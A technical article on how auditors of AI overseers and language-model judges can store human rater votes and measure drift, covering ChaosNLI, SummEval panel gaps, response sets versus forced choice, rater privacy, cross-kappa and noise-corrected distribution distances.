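Sampling error doesn't explain all of this. If only 7% of people would accept the statement about music, at least three out of five raters would accept it only about three times in a thousand. The researchers picked 3–2 items out of thousands, which makes flukes more likely, but the majority labels also shifted towards "definitely correct", which rose from 513 to 741 items in MNLI. Random errors alone are unlikely to cause such a lopsided shift, so the old and new raters probably applied different standards.

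In the most direct test of the first remedy, Nie and colleagues recruited a second group of raters, with no one from the first, and collected another 100 votes on each of 200 items from each part of the dataset. The third part, αNLI, asked which of two events better explained a short story.

| Part of ChaosNLI | Distance between the two distributions | Items with the same majority label |
|---|---|---|
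| αNLI | 0.04 | 97% |
| SNLI | 0.06 | 94% |
| MNLI | 0.07 | 86% |

The measure is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for ones with no overlap. Even if both groups came from the same pool, sampling error would produce distances of about 0.05 with two possible answers and 0.07 with three, so the two groups matched about as closely as 100 votes allow. Even so, 14% of the MNLI majority labels changed, because a shift of a few votes can reverse a near tie. On those items the distribution was much steadier than the label. Both groups had the same instructions and screening, so the comparison is a best case for an auditor who returns to a baseline years later.

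Items on which all five original raters had agreed still drew some disagreement when more people voted. In a pilot, Nie and colleagues collected 50 votes on each of 100 such items from SNLI. They measured disagreement with entropy, which is zero when everyone gives the same answer and rises as the votes spread out. The average entropy was 0.31, roughly that of a split between 91/9 and 95/5, compared with 0.80 for the SNLI items in the main dataset.

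Some of that disagreement was probably carelessness. The researchers mixed very clear items into the work and blocked anyone who scored below 75% on them. Even experienced raters who passed averaged only about 92% on these items. A few careless answers rarely change a majority label, but they remain in a stored distribution, so an auditor who wants distributions needs to include clear test items. The error rate on those items also roughly indicates how much of a 92/8 split is a real difference of opinion.

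### Pictures are more settled

*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, a set of human label distributions for 10,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object, with about 50 votes per image. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) scored how far these votes conflicted with each image's original label. More than 80% of the images scored below 0.1, so the original label was usually a good summary of what people saw.

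Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, encountered the same consensus when they tried to build a harder set. They divided the images into ten levels of disagreement and tried to take up to 200 from each. They got 1,103 images instead of 2,000 because some levels had fewer than 200. For a baseline like CIFAR-10H, collecting 50 votes on every item would mostly confirm what five votes had already shown.

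The recorded vote shares for an item are a noisy estimate of how everyone who could have judged it would have answered. One of Singh and colleagues' datasets, on politeness, has 6.7 votes per item, which gives a standard error of about 0.18 on an item that splits 70/30. Singh and colleagues argue that where raters legitimately disagree, the distribution of their answers is the correct target for a model, not a noisy estimate of one true label. They may be right if that distribution covers everyone who could have judged the item.

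### Finding the divided items takes more votes

An auditor may want to know which items are contested as well as how much people disagree overall. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tested how many votes this requires by drawing smaller samples from the 100 votes ChaosNLI has for each item. Entropy calculated from three votes correlated at only 0.44 with entropy from all 100. The correlation rose to 0.74 with ten votes and 0.85 with 20. These items were among the more difficult in their original datasets, so the correlations might be higher on a baseline that also included many easy items.

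Kohli then trained language models on vote shares from samples of different sizes and measured how much they improved over models trained on majority labels. Three votes per item gave 81% of the improvement that 100 votes gave in matching human distributions, but only 51% of the improvement in being uncertain about items that divided people. With 20 votes, the second figure rose to 89%. Results were similar on DICES, a collection of chatbot conversations that people rated for safety, which is closer to an overseer's work. There, three votes gave 90% of the first improvement and 62% of the second.

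The difference arises because a few votes usually show roughly how popular the most common answer is, while rarer answers need more votes to show up reliably. The percentages for trained models are also too optimistic for an audit, because a model learns from thousands of items and errors on individual items partly cancel. An auditor deciding whether one mismatch matters has only the votes on that item, so the correlations of 0.44, 0.74 and 0.85 are the better guide.

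### More items or more votes per item?

Suppose an auditor can afford 3,000 votes. If the aim is to estimate one overall rate, such as how often the overseer disagrees with individual raters, it is best to spread them thinly. Let $B$ be the total number of votes and $n$ the number per item. The squared standard error of the overall rate is

$$\frac{n\,\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}{B},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance in the mismatch rate between items, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance between votes on the same item. With a fixed budget, this can only grow as $n$ increases. The table uses the same mix of items as before, and an overseer that always gives the most common answer and so has a true mismatch rate of 14.5%.

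| Items × votes per item | Standard error of the overall rate | Standard error of the share on a 70/30 item |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 × 1 | 0.6 points | 46 points |
| 1,000 × 3 | 0.8 points | 26 points |
| 300 × 10 | 1.1 points | 14 points |
| 30 × 100 | 2.9 points | 5 points |

Studies of evaluation budgets disagree, largely because they measured different things. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) measured how reliably a study ranks competing systems, and found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice each.

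In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion for some measures. They simulated two models, one that answered exactly as the human raters did and one whose answers were slightly distorted, and asked how much data a test would need to tell them apart. When the test compared average ratings, it needed at least 25 raters per item, even with 1,000 items. When it counted the items on which one model came closer to the raters than the other, adding items helped more than adding raters per item.

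Pandita and colleagues extended the simulation to tasks with separate categories. On three datasets about toxicity, chatbot safety and offensiveness, comparing majority labels worked best with one or two votes per item and took 1,000 to 2,500 votes in total. Comparing whole distributions took 500 to 1,000 votes and gave the clearest results with 80 to 140 votes per item. They conclude that evaluators can often account for disagreement with 1,000 votes or fewer in total, usually more than ten per item.

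An auditor should be careful with that advice. A thousand votes at 120 per item cover only about eight items. That can work in a simulation where the worse model is slightly worse on every item, but a real overseer may have changed only on medical questions or on requests in one language, and eight items could easily miss that. The simulated models also gave as many answers per item as the human panel, whereas many overseers give one. When the researchers used confidence interval width instead of significance tests, the same comparison of distributions did best with five to seven votes per item on those three datasets. They had not checked the recommendations on newly collected data.

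These simulations also treated votes on different items as independent. In practice, the same rater judges many items, and a strict rater lowers the shares on all of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounts for this, which raises the recommended number of votes per item from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset.

A mixed design would suit many audits. Two or three votes on every item would give the overall disagreement rate, and 20 or more votes on a random subset would show how far the small panels can be trusted. The auditor could also collect extra votes on items where the overseer's verdict later changes. These votes would have to come from people who had not seen the overseer's answer, and would reflect current standards, not those of the original panel. Kohli calls the best way to divide a budget between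 items and votes an open question.

### Smoothing with a prior

Auditors can get more out of a few votes by combining them with what they know about the rest of the baseline. A simple way is to add imaginary votes, called pseudo-counts, before calculating the shares. If an item has $n$ votes, $c_k$ of them for answer $k$, and the auditor adds $a_k$ pseudo-counts to each answer, the smoothed share is

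$$\hat p_k = \frac{c_k + a_k}{n + \sum_j a_j}.$$

The pseudo-counts describe a typical item. Pandita and colleagues fitted values of this kind for their simulations. On the toxicity data, the values were 1.37 and 1.33, so smoothing would turn a 3–0 vote into a share of about 76% instead of 100%. On the offensiveness data, they were 6.08 and 2.88. A 3–0 vote for the usually less common answer would become 5.88 out of 11.96, or 49%, so the best guess after three unanimous votes would still be a nearly even split.

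The smoothed estimate may well be the most accurate guess on average, but it hides unusual items. If people give the less common answer in the overseer's rare but important cases, an auditor should keep the raw counts beside the smoothed shares and fit separate pseudo-counts for different kinds of item.

Smoothing also can't separate items with identical votes, so a 99/1 item and a 70/30 item that each get three matching votes receive the same smoothed share. Kohli's results fit this. With ten votes per item and one pseudo-count divided equally among the answers, models came almost as close to human distributions as models trained on 100 votes, achieving 99% of the possible improvement. On whether models were uncertain about the right items, the figure was 87%, and the gain over unsmoothed votes was not statistically significant.

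A cheaper method, label smoothing, starts from the majority label and adds the same amount of doubt to every item. In Kohli's tests, the strongest version matched the most divided items slightly better than real vote shares did, but its error on clear items was more than twice as large. If an auditor smoothed a baseline of majority labels, a 10–0 item and a 6–4 item would have the same distribution.

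## Whose votes should be stored, and in what form?

Collecting more votes brings the recorded shares closer to the views of the pool the raters came from. It doesn't show whether another pool, or the same people given other options on the form, would have answered differently.

### Two panels, one set of summaries

SummEval contains 1,600 machine-written summaries, one by each of 16 systems for each of 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers scored every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. SummEval released the experts' and crowdworkers' scores separately, and reported in 2021 that the two groups' averages hardly correlated.

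Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, examined what this means for validating a language-model judge. The judge was Qwen2.5-Instruct, in six sizes from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. It scored every summary on each quality, and Narayanan correlated its scores with each panel's averages. These are the results for the largest version:

| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers | One crowdworker and the other four |
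|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The judge's same scores look reasonably good against the experts and useless against the crowdworkers. An auditor who used experts one year and crowdworkers the next would have seen the average correlation fall from 0.55 to 0.04, even though the judge had not changed.

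A better judge would not have closed the gap. From the smallest model to the largest, the judge's average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while its correlation with the crowdworkers stayed between 0.02 and 0.05. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the judge did.

The crowdworkers weren't answering at random either, since each one's scores correlated well with those of the other four. Narayanan calculated how much of the variation in each panel's scores depended on which system had written the summary. For the experts it was 18% to 34%, depending on the quality being rated. For the crowdworkers it was about 1%, which is what chance would produce, so their scores could not help anyone find out which system wrote better summaries. Their scores depended more on the article, which accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation, where chance would give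 about 6%.

### Why correcting for noise misses the gap

Researchers often correct a correlation for noise in the human scores. They estimate the panel's reliability $R$, which is the correlation they would expect between its averages and those of another panel of the same size and kind. Then they divide:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{R}}.$$

For coherence, the reliability $R$ was 0.79 for the three experts and 0.83 for the five crowdworkers. The correction raises the judge's correlation with the experts from 0.57 to 0.64 and with the crowdworkers from 0.030 to 0.033. Noise alone could explain the difference between the two correlations only if the crowdworkers' reliability were about 0.002.

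A reliability of 0.83 means that another five crowdworkers of the same kind would probably produce similar averages. Researchers calculate it only from scores within one panel, so it can't show whether crowdworkers and experts meant the same thing by "coherence". The close match between the two groups of 100 raters in ChaosNLI has the same limitation, because both groups came from the same pool.

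Narayanan suggests an easy check for anyone comparing systems, which is to test whether the panel's scores differ between systems by more than chance. The crowdworkers would have failed this check. A panel could pass it and still measure the wrong thing, and the check is of little use when the aim isn't to rank systems. An auditor of a safety filter could instead check whether the panel separates a few obviously harmful answers from obviously harmless ones.

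### Different people or different procedures?

The two panels had the same instructions, but the experts scored the summaries in two rounds and could see one another's first scores in the second, while the crowdworkers scored in a single anonymous round. Before the experts saw one another's scores, they agreed less than the crowdworkers did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 against 0.49. In the second round, the experts' alpha was 0.71. Some of this later reliability probably comes from seeing one another's scores, and new experts working alone might not reproduce their averages as closely as $R$ suggests.

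The study can't separate the effect of the people from that of the procedure, and it doesn't show that either panel was right. It covers only one dataset, one family of judges and one prompt template. Repeating it elsewhere would be difficult. Narayanan checked 13 collections used to validate judges and concluded that few resources offer separate scores from two identifiable panels on the same items. There is a precedent in machine translation, where professional translators and crowdworkers ranked systems differently, and some automatic metrics agreed more closely with the professionals.

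A gap this large may be unusual, but an auditor who has to replace a panel should have any old raters who are still available judge some of the same items as the new raters before treating their votes as interchangeable.

### When the form allows only one answer

The votes also depend on how the auditor asks the question. Guerdan and colleagues compare forced choice, in which a rater must pick one answer, with response sets, in which a rater marks every answer that seems reasonable. If the question is whether a comment is toxic, a rater making a forced choice must pick "toxic" or "not toxic", but a rater giving a response set can also mark both.

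They model a forced choice in three steps. The rater interprets the item and finds one or more answers reasonable. The rater may then make an error, such as overlooking an answer that a more careful reading would have brought up. Finally, the rater picks one of the remaining answers. In symbols,

$$O = F\,E\,\theta^*,$$

where $\theta^*$ holds the share of raters who would give each response set if they worked carefully, $E$ the probabilities of error, $F$ the probabilities of picking each answer from each set, and $O$ the vote shares that the auditor ends up storing.

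Suppose that, on careful reading, 50% of raters would accept only "not toxic", 10% only "toxic", and 40% either answer. If one rater in ten mistakenly gives one of the other two responses, with equal probability, the recorded shares become 47.5%, 13.5% and 39%. If raters who accept both answers must pick one, and choose "not toxic" three times out of four, the stored votes are 77% "not toxic" and 23% "toxic". An overseer that answers "toxic" then seems to contradict 77% of the panel, although only half the raters would reject its verdict on careful reading.

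The auditor can't work backwards from the votes. The three panels below make no errors, and each gives "toxic" 30% of its votes.

| | Panel A | Panel B | Panel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only "not toxic" | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| Accept only "toxic" | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Accept both | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Share of those who then choose "toxic" | – | 50% | 30% |
| **Votes for "toxic"** | **30%** | **30%** | **30%** |
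| **Would accept "toxic"** | **30%** | **60%** | **100%** |

If a company wants to remove any comment that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic, it should keep the comment judged by Panel A and remove the other two. But the stored distributions for all three comments are identical, and a thousand more votes of the same kind would not separate them. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without errors, an auditor can recover the response sets from forced choices only if the form has a separate answer for each possible set. For a yes/no question, the auditor can add the answer "both are reasonable" and tell raters always to use it when it applies.

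An overseer can consistently favor one answer when two seem reasonable. For example, it might interpret comments exactly as Panel B does but always pick "toxic" when it could accept either answer. Over many runs, it would answer "toxic" 60% of the time, twice as often as the panel. If an update reversed that habit, the overseer would never answer "toxic" on this item, and an auditor would see a large change in its verdicts even though it still interpreted the comment the same way. The change would still matter to the people whose comments the overseer removes, but a clearer rule for borderline cases might be enough to fix it.

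To simplify the model, Guerdan and colleagues assume that, on a given item, all raters have the same error rates and choose between acceptable answers in the same way. Real panels include some careless raters and some strict ones, so the estimated shares could be wrong even when the form is well designed.

### What forced choices do to the choice of a judge

Guerdan and colleagues tested the practical effect on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments that people rated for toxicity. The votes they could recover distinguish "very toxic" from "toxic" but combine "not toxic" with "hard to say". The data don't show how many people in the combined group would also have accepted "toxic", so the researchers assumed a probability, $\beta$, that each of them would, and repeated the analysis with values from 0 to 0.4. Even a modest $\beta$ can change the outcome. If 30% of raters voted "toxic"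 and $\beta$ is 0.3, then $0.30 + 0.3 \times 0.70 = 51\%$, a majority, would accept that label.

The study compared five language models as judges, all now long out of date. The usual validation picks the judge that most often matches the majority label. The study then calculated each judge's consistency, meaning how often it agreed with the human panel on whether to remove a comment, with the threshold at one half.

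| $\beta$ | Consistency of the usual choice (Claude Sonnet 3.5) | Most consistent judge | Its consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.68 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | Mistral Small | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | Mistral Small | 1.00 |

The usual validation chose the best judge when $\beta$ was 0.2 or less, but when $\beta$ was 0.3 it chose one that did 34% worse, the figure an early version of the paper gave as its main result.

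Mistral Small's success is a little suspicious. Its consistency rose from 0.06 when $\beta$ was 0 to 1.00 when $\beta$ was 0.4. A judge that called nearly every comment toxic would produce this pattern, because a higher $\beta$ pushes more comments over the threshold. The alternative metric that the researchers came to favour, which uses mean squared error to compare the share of response sets that include each answer, also failed in part of this experiment. It selected Mistral Small when $\beta$ was 0, 0.1 or 0.2, although Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the better judge at those values.

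The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), extended the tests to nine commercial models and 11 rating tasks. The usual validation chose judges up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. This worst-case figure replaces the earlier 34% as the headline result. In both versions, the researchers modelled the human response sets instead of collecting them. Their experiments show that forced choices can badly mislead someone choosing a judge, but not how often this happens with real panels.

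The early version also included simulations, in which collecting one rating per item on a form with an answer for every response set worked as well for selecting judges as collecting three on a form that lacked some of those answers. Rater errors usually affected the ranking of judges less than forced selection did, because all the judges are compared with the same human votes, including the errors. This is less reassuring for an auditor who tracks one overseer, since errors still change its measured agreement.

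Response sets may take raters more effort. According to the guide to the team's software, which Guerdan posted on GitHub as lguerdan, they could be easier than a forced choice on simple questions but slower when there are many options. The guide also suggests that auditors who already have a baseline of forced choices collect about 100 ratings in both formats to estimate the missing response sets, or try several values of $\beta$ to see whether their conclusion changes. If neither is possible, it recommends comparing whole distributions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the square of the distance used for ChaosNLI.

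### Why shares are not enough

Suppose ten raters judge ten items and every item splits 7–3. The stored distributions are the same whether the same three people dissented each time or the dissenters varied from item to item. If the same three dissented, the auditor has found either a minority with a consistent view or three people who misread the instructions. If the dissenters varied, the items may simply be hard.

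*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) describes four levels of detail in published datasets. Most datasets contain only one label per item. Some give the share of votes for each label, others give each rater's votes under an anonymous code, and a few add information about the raters' backgrounds.

Researchers calculated kappa between each rater and the majority on eight labelling tasks to see whom the majority label leaves out. For "disgust", 27 of 82 raters had a kappa below 0.3. For sentiment, more than 450 of 1,481 raters had very low agreement with the majority. The researchers accept that carelessness or misunderstanding may explain some of these cases, but an auditor can't investigate them without knowing which votes came from the same person.

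The sentiment data also included the raters' backgrounds. White raters had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority label, and Black raters 0.37. This difference was statistically significant but small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which was about 0.26. Gender and political affiliation made no significant difference. A baseline that recorded only the raters' race would therefore miss most of the variation between them, while a code for each rater would preserve it.

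### What to store with each vote

Alongside the item and the verdict, an auditor should store these fields:

| Field | What to record | What it allows an auditor to do later |
|---|---|---|
| Rater identifier | One code for all of a person's votes | Find careless or unusually strict raters, and compare a returning rater with their own earlier verdicts |
| Panel | Recruitment, screening and training, and whether raters saw other people's scores or an overseer's suggestions | Recruit a comparable panel, and keep experts' votes apart from crowdworkers' |
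| Date | Day and time of the vote | Look for fatigue and for gradual changes in standards |
| Version of the instructions | The exact text that the rater saw | Set aside votes that a later rule has made obsolete |
| Answer format | The options and their order, and whether raters could choose a tie or several answers | Calculate the expected mismatch for the same format that the overseer uses |
| Confidence | How sure the rater was | Separate firm verdicts from slight preferences |
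| Reasons | A sentence or two on why | See whether raters who disagreed had read the item differently |

Item identifiers also need care. SummEval's refers to the news article, so relying on it alone would merge 1,600 summaries into 100 items. Narayanan also found a public copy with only one averaged score per summary for each quality, which makes it impossible to compare the panels. Another researcher published alphas without saying which panel they described, and Narayanan determined that it was the experts by recalculating the figures for both.

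Recording which version of the instructions each rater used matters most when a company revises them often, as Netflix does with its guidelines for explanations. If a new rule reverses the correct verdict on some items, the auditor can remove the old votes on those items and keep the rest. If only the date of each vote were stored, the auditor would have to guess which raters had seen the new rule.

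Confidence ratings can help predict which verdicts will last. When people compared the same pairs of AI answers twice, they repeated their slight preferences less often than the rest. But raters can become more confident with practice, as they did when they labelled social influence techniques. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that "very sure" means the same thing in different years.

Raters' reasons for their verdicts take the longest to collect, so an auditor could ask for them on only a sample of items. These reasons may later help settle whether an overseer whose verdict differs from the panel's made a mistake or detected something the raters missed.

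### Privacy

The more fields a record has, the more it reveals about the raters. A code that replaces a name still links all of one person's votes, which may show what that person thinks about politics, religion or sex. Background information makes the person easier to identify. The sentiment data that Prabhakaran and colleagues analysed included two Middle Eastern raters and one non-binary rater. Anyone who knew that such a person had taken part could probably find all their answers. Exact working times and written reasons add further clues.

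Prabhakaran and colleagues urge developers to publish each rater's votes, preferably anonymously. They want developers to add raters' backgrounds only when this can be done responsibly, which they acknowledge is "tricky". They also ask developers to document how they recruited and selected the raters, which reveals much less about each person because it describes the panel as a whole.

An audit also doesn't require publishing the full record. A developer could keep that record, let outside auditors examine it under a confidentiality agreement, and publish a reduced version. The reduced version might give the month of each vote instead of the minute, leave out the written reasons, and give raters new codes in each dataset so that nobody can follow them from one to another. These steps lower the risk of raters being identified but don't remove it, because a long series of unusual votes can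 still be recognisable.

But leaving out raters' backgrounds prevents outsiders from checking whether the majority label regularly overrides one group. The choice is hardest for small groups. Prabhakaran and colleagues excluded groups with fewer than 50 raters because they had too little data to analyse, so publishing those raters' backgrounds would have exposed them without supporting that analysis. For most drift audits, anonymous codes and a good description of the panel would be enough. Before raters start, the developer should tell them what it will store and who may see it, because it may have no way to reach them for consent years later.

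## How can drift be measured against the raters' own disagreement?

An auditor who has kept every vote can compare the full set with a later set on the same items. The later votes may come from a new panel or from running the overseer several times on each item. Any two sets will differ somewhat, so the auditor checks whether votes differ more between the sets than within each one.

### Agreement between two panels

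Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, devised a statistic for this, called cross-kappa. It works like Cohen's kappa, except that every pair of votes contains one from each set:

$$\kappa_x = 1 - \frac{d_o}{d_e}.$$

The auditor calculates the observed disagreement $d_o$ by pairing each old vote on an item with each new vote on the same item and taking the share of pairs that differ. The expected disagreement $d_e$ is the same share when every old vote is paired with every new vote, regardless of item. Cross-kappa is 1 when all the old and new votes on each item agree, and about 0 when knowing an old vote on an item doesn't help predict a new one. The two sets can have different numbers of votes, and a version of the formula allows for missing votes.

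Cross-kappa is hard to interpret alone because it depends on the mix of items. In the earlier baseline of 1,000 items (700 at 95/5, 200 at 70/30 and 100 at 50/50), two people from the same pool differ 20% of the time. If the majority answer is "acceptable" on half of the 900 items that have a majority and "unacceptable" on the other half, the disagreement expected by chance is 50% and kappa is 0.60. If the majority answer is "acceptable" on all 900, the disagreement expected by chance is only 25% and kappa is 0.19. In that second case, a new panel exactly like the old one would also have a cross-kappa of 0.19, so the low value would not indicate drift.

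Wong and colleagues therefore divide cross-kappa by the square root of the product of the two panels' internal reliabilities, meaning the kappa among the old raters and the kappa among the new ones:

$$\text{normalised } \kappa_x = \frac{\kappa_x}{\sqrt{\kappa_{\text{old}}\,\kappa_{\text{new}}}}.$$

Suppose the old and new panels each have an internal reliability of 0.40. If cross-kappa is 0.38, the normalised value is 0.38/0.40 = 0.95. The new raters agree with the old ones almost as well as the old ones agreed among themselves, so there is no sign of drift. If cross-kappa is 0.20, the normalised value is 0.50, and the panels differ by more than their internal disagreement can explain. Both panels fall short of the minimum kappa of 0.6 that many journals expect, but an auditor can still learn something from comparing them.

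The normalised value approximates the correlation that the two panels' average verdicts would have if every item had unlimited votes. Wong and colleagues calculated both figures for 93 comparisons, and the two sets of results correlated at 0.99. They left confidence intervals as an open problem but suggested a block bootstrap. An auditor could do this by repeatedly drawing whole items at random, with all their votes, and recalculating the statistic each time.

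### Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur

The 93 comparisons came from about four million judgments of facial expressions in videos. Raters in the three cities used the same platform and form to mark which of 30 emotions they saw, or that they were unsure. At most two people per city judged each video.

| Label | Cities | Internal kappas | Cross-kappa | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.60, 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
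| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contemplation | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.05, 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Shame | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.02, 0.44 | 0.21 | 2.31 |

The two cities barely agreed with each other about awe (cross-kappa 0.08), but people within each city hardly agreed about it either, and after normalisation the cities look fairly similar. Contentment, which also divided Kuala Lumpur and Budapest in Inel and colleagues' data, is more worrying for an auditor, because raters within each city agreed reasonably well. Someone who replaced a Mexico City panel with one from Kuala Lumpur and checked only the new panel's internal reliability would have thought the labels had improved.

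Kuala Lumpur had the highest internal agreement of the three cities on all 31 labels. Yet its median normalised value was 0.74 with Mexico City and 0.48 with Budapest, compared with 0.86 between Mexico City and Budapest. Raters who agree closely may share a local habit or a simplified reading of the instructions. As with SummEval's experts and crowdworkers, a low value between an old panel and a new one can arise just because the auditor hired different people.

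The value of 2.31 for shame is impossible for a correlation. Mexico City's internal kappa was only 0.02, and dividing by the square root of a tiny, badly estimated number inflates the result. If that kappa had been 0.10, the normalised value would have been 1.01. Seven of the 93 values exceeded 1. Where either panel's internal reliability is close to zero, an auditor should report the three kappas separately instead of dividing.

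### A panel that becomes stricter about everything

Normalised cross-kappa mostly measures whether two panels favour the same items, so it can miss a general change in strictness. Suppose raters once approved half the items 95% of the time and the other half 65%, and a new panel approves every item ten percentage points less often. The normalised value is still 0.96.

With two possible answers, and enough votes to ignore sampling error, it equals the correlation between the panels' shares multiplied by

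$$\frac{2\sqrt{P(1-P)\,Q(1-Q)}}{P(1-Q)+Q(1-P)},$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the two panels' overall approval rates. In the example the correlation is 1, because every share fell by the same amount. The rates are 0.8 and 0.7, which makes the factor 0.96. An auditor who stopped there would report no drift, although the new panel rejects 50% more answers than the old one did. Comparing the overall approval rates would reveal this particular change. To find changes that go in different directions on different items, the auditor has to measure the distance between the two distributions on each item.

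### Distances between distributions

The simplest measure is total variation, which is half the sum of the differences between the shares:

$$TV(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|.$$

When an item has two possible answers, total variation is the change in either answer's share. If the split goes from 70/30 to 50/50, the total variation is 0.20.

Jensen–Shannon divergence, whose square root appeared earlier as the distance used for ChaosNLI, compares entropies. If $m$ is the average of the two distributions and $H$ is entropy,

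$$JSD(p,q) = H(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(q).$$

DeDeo, Hawkins and colleagues (2013), in *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows*, explain the divergence with an observer who walks into a random trial at London's Old Bailey and hears a single word. The divergence is how much that word reduces the observer's uncertainty about whether the trial will end in a guilty verdict, if both outcomes are equally likely. In an audit, the word corresponds to a single vote, and the uncertainty is about whether that vote came from the old set or the new one. With entropy in bits, the divergence ranges from 0, when a vote gives no information about which set it came from, to 1, when it identifies the set with certainty.

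Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.03 bits when the raters' split goes from 70/30 to 50/50, and 0.06 bits when it goes from 95/5 to 75/25, though the share moves by 20 points both times. The measure therefore gives more weight to new dissent on an item that used to be nearly unanimous, which may suit a safety audit. Kullback–Leibler divergence, a related measure, becomes infinite if the new set of ratings contains an answer that nobody gave before, which would happen very often with three votes per item.

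Published values are easy to misread because conventions differ. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026), which describes a way to make judges match human vote shares, uses natural logarithms and reports the square root of the divergence. The change from 70/30 to 50/50 then scores 0.14 instead of 0.03.

### Small samples look like drift

Both measures are zero when the recorded shares are identical and positive otherwise, so sampling error pushes them up even when nothing has changed. The table shows the average result when two sets of votes come from the same unchanged 70/30 item.

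| Votes in each set | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 30 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| *True change from 70/30 to 50/50* | *0.20* | *0.03* |

With ten votes in each set, chance alone produces a larger average divergence than the true divergence between a 70/30 item and a 50/50 item. A real shift between those two splits would raise the average total variation only from 0.16 to 0.24.

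*Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) restates the classical result that entropy calculated from $n$ votes on $r$ possible answers is too low by about $(r-1)/2n$, in natural units. Jensen–Shannon divergence subtracts the average entropy of the two sets of votes from the entropy of the pooled set. The pooled set has twice as many votes and so half the error, which makes the divergence too high by about $(r-1)/4n$. This bias grows with the number of answer options, and adding more items doesn't reduce it because the error is in the same direction for every item.

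Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, compared four language models with human raters on GoEmotions, using all 28 of its labels. The models' average divergence from the human votes was 0.45 to 0.59 bits. Even a model that knew the true shares exactly would score 0.27 on average if three people voted on a text for which four emotions were equally popular. A smaller model trained on this dataset scored 0.30 against the same human votes, so the four models were further from people than they had to be, though by much less than the raw figures suggest.

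Comparing human raters with each other gives a fairer reference point. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) reports a total variation of 0.49 between a group of models and the human raters on a detailed set of labels. When the researchers split the human raters into two groups, the groups differed by 0.45. On a coarser set of labels, the model-human figure was 0.32 and the human-human figure was 0.19, a wider gap. Splitting the raters leaves fewer votes in each group, which inflates the human-human figure, so the models' real disadvantage may be somewhat larger than the reported gaps.

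### Subtracting the noise

For two possible answers, the auditor can remove the bias exactly by working with squared differences. If $p$ and $q$ are the observed shares from $n$ old votes and $m$ new ones, the corrected squared difference is

$$(p-q)^2 - \frac{p(1-p)}{n-1} - \frac{q(1-q)}{m-1}.$$

Sampling error adds its variance to the squared difference, and the last two terms are unbiased estimates of how much each set of votes adds. Population geneticists use the same expression to compare how common a gene variant is in two populations. *Fast and accurate joint inference of coancestry parameters for populations and/or individuals* (Mary-Huard and Balding, 2023) gives it as part of a standard estimator of genetic distance.

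Suppose seven of ten old raters and five of ten new ones approve an answer. Subtracting the corrections, 0.023 and 0.028, from the squared difference of 0.04 leaves −0.011. The 20-point gap is smaller than sampling error would typically produce, so it gives no evidence of change. With 100 votes in each set, the same shares leave 0.035, or a change of about 19 points.

The auditor should keep the negative values because they cancel the positive flukes when averaged over items. Replacing them with zero would bring the bias back. On 1,000 unchanged 70/30 items with ten votes in each set, the average would have a standard error of about 0.002. An average of 0.004, equivalent to a six-point change on every item, would be distinguishable from noise, even though nobody could detect a change that small on any single item.

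To express drift relative to existing disagreement, the auditor can divide by the chance that an old vote and a new one differ:

$$F = \frac{\sum \left[(p-q)^2 - \frac{p(1-p)}{n-1} - \frac{q(1-q)}{m-1}\right]}{\sum \left[p(1-q)+q(1-p)\right]}.$$

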